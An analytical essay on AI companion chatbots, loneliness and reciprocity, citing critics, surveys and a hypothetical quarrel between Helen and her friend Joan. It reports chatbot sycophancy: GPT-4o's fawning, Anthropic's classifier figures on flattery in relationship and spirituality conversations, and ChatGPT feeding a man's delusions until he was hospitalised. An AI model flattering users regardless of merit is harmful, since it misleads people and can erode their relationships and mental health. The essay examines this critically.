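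Horning had made a similar point about social media in "Sick of Myself". Here he adds that tired people look for "shortcuts to having a legible social self", or for distractions from needing one. He mentions shopping, substance abuse and compulsive use of social media. steveo recognised the description. steveo never joined a conversation on music gear forums, but felt like part of the group by buying what the regulars bought.

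The regulars didn't know steveo was there, so they could ask for nothing in return. A chatbot, though not among the shortcuts in the passage, would suit a reader like this very well. It would talk about music gear all night, and no strangers would be there to think a question was stupid.

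## Companions, loneliness and flattery, mid-2024 to 2026

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a case for AI companions in remarks to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which FlowingData reproduced at length. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. He knew people worried that AI friends would replace meeting in person, but he thought they probably would not. He said physical company is better in many ways, but people often feel lonely and have less connection than they want.

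FlowingData doubted that anyone wants 15 friends, and Zuckerberg was plainly giving the figure from memory, but his argument would survive a smaller number. The idea that friends are in short supply is a bigger problem for it. In a bread shortage, the people who need bread and the people who bake it are mostly different. But if the average American wants a dozen more friends, the many people looking for a friend are also willing to be one, so something other than a shortage must be keeping them apart.

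Loneliness probably comes partly from the friction of dealing with other people. A companion chatbot removes most of that friction for its user. Two lonely neighbours who each use one may feel better, but the chatbots do nothing to bring them together.

Horning's view of Meta gives a reason to distrust the offer. In *Sycophancy as a Service*, Audrey Watters quotes him describing Meta as a company whose engineers "work to turn people into data". An entertainment platform is one way to do this, because it reduces users to the information they consume. That information seems to come "from no one in particular", and its only purpose is to keep them watching and producing more information.

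Horning was writing about social media there, and the description only partly fits a companion. His point about data still applies, since someone who tells a chatbot why she is lonely reveals much more than someone who watches a video to the end. But a companion has a name and a way of talking, and its messages seem to come from someone in particular. That makes it easier for the user to forget that a company has its own reasons for keeping her talking.

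However, the case against AI friends has to rest on what their users get and what they miss, not on the motives of the companies that make them. A company can want its customers to come back, as bakers do, and still sell a good product.

### One quarrel, told twice

A man named Schiffmann spent $1 million advertising an AI pendant called Friend on the New York subway. On the posters he promised support at any hour and defined a friend as someone who "listens, responds, and supports you". A columnist in Prospect called this a narcissistic view of friendship, but added that many people have had a human friendship in which one person did all the listening, and that sometimes they were the ones at fault. Schiffmann's definition therefore describes a real kind of friendship from the talker's point of view.

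Suppose Helen skips her sister's birthday dinner because she is tired. Her sister phones the next day and calls her selfish, and Helen hangs up. At midnight she tells a companion chatbot about it. It replies that she sounds worn out and that "selfish" was a harsh word, and offers to draft a message. Helen feels better and goes to sleep.

A better chatbot might have asked whether she had warned her sister that she wasn't coming. She hadn't, and the question might have made her think. A chatbot can therefore supply disagreement.

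On Saturday Helen tells her friend Joan. Joan knows the sister too, and has heard that she spent two days cooking. She also tells Helen that Helen did the same thing to her in March, and that it hurt. When Helen asks for help with the message, Joan refuses and tells her to ring. Then Joan, who has had a bad week too, asks whether Helen could drive her to the hospital on Thursday.

Helen could have given the chatbot some of what Joan knew by typing more, but she couldn't have told it that Joan was hurt, because she didn't know. Helen can learn how she treats people from the hurt Joan felt when Helen left her waiting at a restaurant. A chatbot has no such experience of Helen to share with her.

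If a company programmed a companion to sound hurt, the company would be deciding when Helen ought to feel guilty. If she pays a subscription, the most profitable time would be when she is about to cancel. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes users growing more dependent on a synthetic companion they have to pay to stay in touch with. A companion that made demands on Helen would not make this relationship reciprocal, because the demands would really be the company's.

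Chatbots can also refuse requests, but Helen can get around a refusal by rewording her request or opening another app. She has no substitute for Joan, who risked a second quarrel by saying no. For the same reason, Joan's sympathy means more to Helen when she gets it.

Schiffmann's definition leaves out the lift to the hospital. Helen has spent the week thinking of herself as tired and wronged, and on Thursday somebody needs her. People with nobody to talk to often also have nobody who needs a lift from them, and a chatbot can help only with the first problem.

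Joan might have been worse company than this. She could have taken Helen's side out of loyalty, repeated everything to the sister, or been too busy to listen. Horning's 2018 defence of bots was partly a warning against comparing machines with an ideal of human company. Helen can also talk to both, the chatbot at midnight and Joan on Saturday, but the danger is that by Saturday she feels well enough not to bring it up.

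### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise its user regardless of merit. Watters wrote about it after users complained that GPT-4o had become too fawning and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted that it was "annoying". The journalist Casey Newton thought such systems were trying too hard to be people's friends, and saw the same fault in Meta's. Watters blames the pursuit of engagement, since nearly all digital businesses want more time on screen and flattery turned out to keep people using chatbots.

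Horning had compared GPT-4o a year earlier to a feed that could tell users how everything was centred on them, and the complaints suggest this was a good guess. They also count against the more pessimistic parts of his account. If users had learned to enjoy passivity, they should have enjoyed the praise, but many found it irritating and complained enough that Altman had to respond. They may have objected only because the flattery was obvious, since users are unlikely to complain about flattery that they take for good judgment.

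Watters also discusses human flatterers. The journalist Ben Smith had reported on private group chats among venture capitalists, including Marc Andreessen, and other influential people who felt they could not speak freely in public. Watters thinks they built an echo chamber where they assure one another that their ideas are brilliant.

This example counts against the idea that reciprocity cures flattery. The men in these chats can refuse or hurt one another and ask for favours, but according to Watters they still flatter one another. Joan was useful to Helen partly because she was also a friend of Helen's sister. If all of Helen's friends had disliked her sister, they might have been no more useful than the chatbot.

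Anthropic has published figures on how often its chatbot Claude flatters people who ask for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a post of 3 May 2026. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. The classifier flagged sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

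Helen's midnight conversation belongs to a category in which Claude was nearly three times as likely to flatter as it was overall. One possible reason is that a person describing a quarrel usually gives only one side of it. This also makes flattery harder for the classifier to detect. If Helen never mentions the two days of cooking, a sympathetic answer will look proportionate to anyone who reads the conversation, so the true rate could be higher than 25%. It could also be lower if the classifier sometimes labeled deserved sympathy as flattery.

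By the same measure, three-quarters of the relationship conversations contained no sycophancy. Friends might well take each other's side more than 25% of the time, but there is no comparable figure for them. The results also concern a general assistant, and a company selling a pendant called Friend may make different choices. The results are good evidence that flattery is more common where it could damage a relationship, but they cannot show whether anyone talked to Claude instead of a friend, because the classifier assessed only the conversations.

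jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter* describes a much more serious case. ChatGPT was willing to entertain every far-fetched idea that a man named Tan put to it, where a sceptical person might have stopped him early. He ended up in hospital, convinced that the objects around him, down to the rubbish in his room, were living beings in a simulation. His human friends eventually urged him to get help.

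Tan later joined online support groups for people with similar experiences. He noticed that recovery meant giving up a special mission to save the world and going back to being "just plain old you". Having such a mission is close to the sense of being singled out, which Horning thought people enjoyed in a feed. The essay accepts that such breakdowns are rare, but argues that the attraction of artificial attention is not. Tan's story is more about flattery than replacement, because he still had friends, who helped him in a way the chatbot had failed to.

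### People with no better company

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, an essay for The New Yorker, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) takes seriously the situation of people who have no one like Joan. He, two other psychologists and a philosopher had already published a paper in praise of empathic AI. The case for companions is strongest for someone like a widower of 88 who can't easily leave his flat and whose friends have died. He isn't choosing a chatbot over another person. Telling him, truthfully, that friendship requires reciprocity wouldn't help him.

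Horning's view that a chatbot cannot reciprocate doesn't imply that it is worthless. In 2012 he compared a robot lover to a novel and saw no harm in either. The widower can enjoy his chatbot as he might enjoy a book or the radio, but his family would be mistaken to treat it as a reason to stop visiting.

Bloom has reservations about recommending companions, as his title suggests. He thinks the discomfort of loneliness shapes people, and they may not like what they become without it. Helen might have rung her sister back because of the discomfort she felt after the phone call. The widower's discomfort can't lead to anything like that, so he loses little if a chatbot relieves it.

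This gives Bloom's defence a limit that Zuckerberg's lacks. Zuckerberg was talking about the average American, who he said has some friends, though fewer than three. The Prospect columnist thought Schiffmann was aiming at young people who are tired of messy roommates and inclined to cancel plans, but people with roommates at least have company. Horning's criticism is much stronger against products aimed at people who already have some company than against the widower's chatbot.

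It offers less guidance on people in between. A shy boy of 17 who has just changed schools might rehearse conversations with a chatbot and then try talking to classmates at lunch, or he might enjoy the rehearsals enough to skip lunch. The chatbot doesn't reciprocate in either case, so its lack of reciprocity can't explain why one is better than the other.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *A reluctant (and partial) defence of Mark Zuckerberg's claims about AI friends*, defends a different part of Zuckerberg's argument. Zuckerberg had predicted that the stigma around such uses of AI would fade as society found the vocabulary to explain why they were valuable and why the people who chose them were rational. Carrigan calls this a bleak vision but thinks the vocabulary will change, and he expects the change to grow out of the cultures that users form around these services. He argues that Meta's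 power alone could not bring it about, and cites the metaverse, the virtual world Meta had promoted, as a warning against overrating what a powerful company can do.

Horning could accept Carrigan's forecast without changing his mind about companion chatbots. He argued in 2020 that TikTok's users learn to be people the feed can satisfy. Companion users might likewise learn to want the company a chatbot can give, and then sincerely call it valuable.

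This answer could dismiss anything users said, because complaints would show that companions are bad and praise would show that companions have conditioned people to like them. Horning admitted to a version of this mistake in 2012, when he said he had assumed that other people were less subtle than he was about fiction. To avoid it, a critic has to look at what users do as well as how they describe it, such as whether they see their friends less often than before.

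Carrigan's point about user cultures also weakens explanations based mainly on what companies want. If people develop these habits among themselves, better conduct by Meta would not end them. And people who swap advice about their chatbots are talking to other people, as Tan was in his support groups.

Carrigan quotes Punya Mishra and Melissa Warr, who argue that people can't protect themselves merely by refusing to use AI companions, because they will still live in a world that companions have shaped. Horning had argued in 2014 that nobody could opt out of a society the internet had already changed. Joan may never talk to a chatbot, but if Helen and three other friends take their quarrels to one, they will call Joan less often, and a survey of chatbot users would miss her loss.

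### Do chatbots take the place of people?

Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media, found in a 2025 survey that 52% of US teenagers used chatbot companions regularly, according to jasmi.news. This figure doesn't show whether companions flatter teenagers or replace their friends, since regular users can include both teenagers who still see their friends and those who have stopped seeing anyone.

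In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) reflect on their interviews with people who use language models for companionship and for emotional or therapeutic support. Participants repeatedly answered "When I'm alone" when asked at what time of day they turned to chatbots.

This seems to support Zuckerberg only in part. A woman who talks to a chatbot because she can't sleep at three in the morning is not neglecting a friend, since she would hardly have rung one at that hour. But participants also mentioned the time after a work meeting and before a date. People who are alone for ten minutes at those times may still have friends to contact, and many might once have messaged one.

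Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* adds that participants wanted different things. Some used a chatbot to get through being alone, while others treated it as a relief and a refuge. Bloom's defence fits the first group best. The second group is closer to the old worry, which Horning discussed in 2018, that people might come to prefer machines because machines make no demands on them. The interviews make both uses believable, but they can't show how common either is, because the researchers set out to study people who already used chatbots in this way. They also can't show how participants' days would have gone without a chatbot.

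OpenAI has studied how ChatGPT affects people's well-being. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the researchers, told Platformer that ChatGPT was then designed mostly as a tool for work, and that effects on well-being would matter more as companies built chatbots to be personal companions. Findings about a work tool would therefore be weak evidence that a product like Friend is safe, and they might understate any harm it does.

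Platformer suggests that companies look for early signs of an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot, perhaps with automatic classifiers like the ones OpenAI used. A classifier might detect that Helen now talks to her companion for four hours a night, but it would have more trouble detecting that she no longer rings Joan, unless she mentioned it.

A randomised trial is a better test of whether chatbots replace human company. Researchers randomly assign people to use a companion chatbot or go without, then compare how much time each group spends with other people. Random assignment matters because lonely people may seek out chatbots, which would make heavy users look isolated even if the chatbots had done them no harm. But a trial that follows only the users doesn't measure what happens to their friends.
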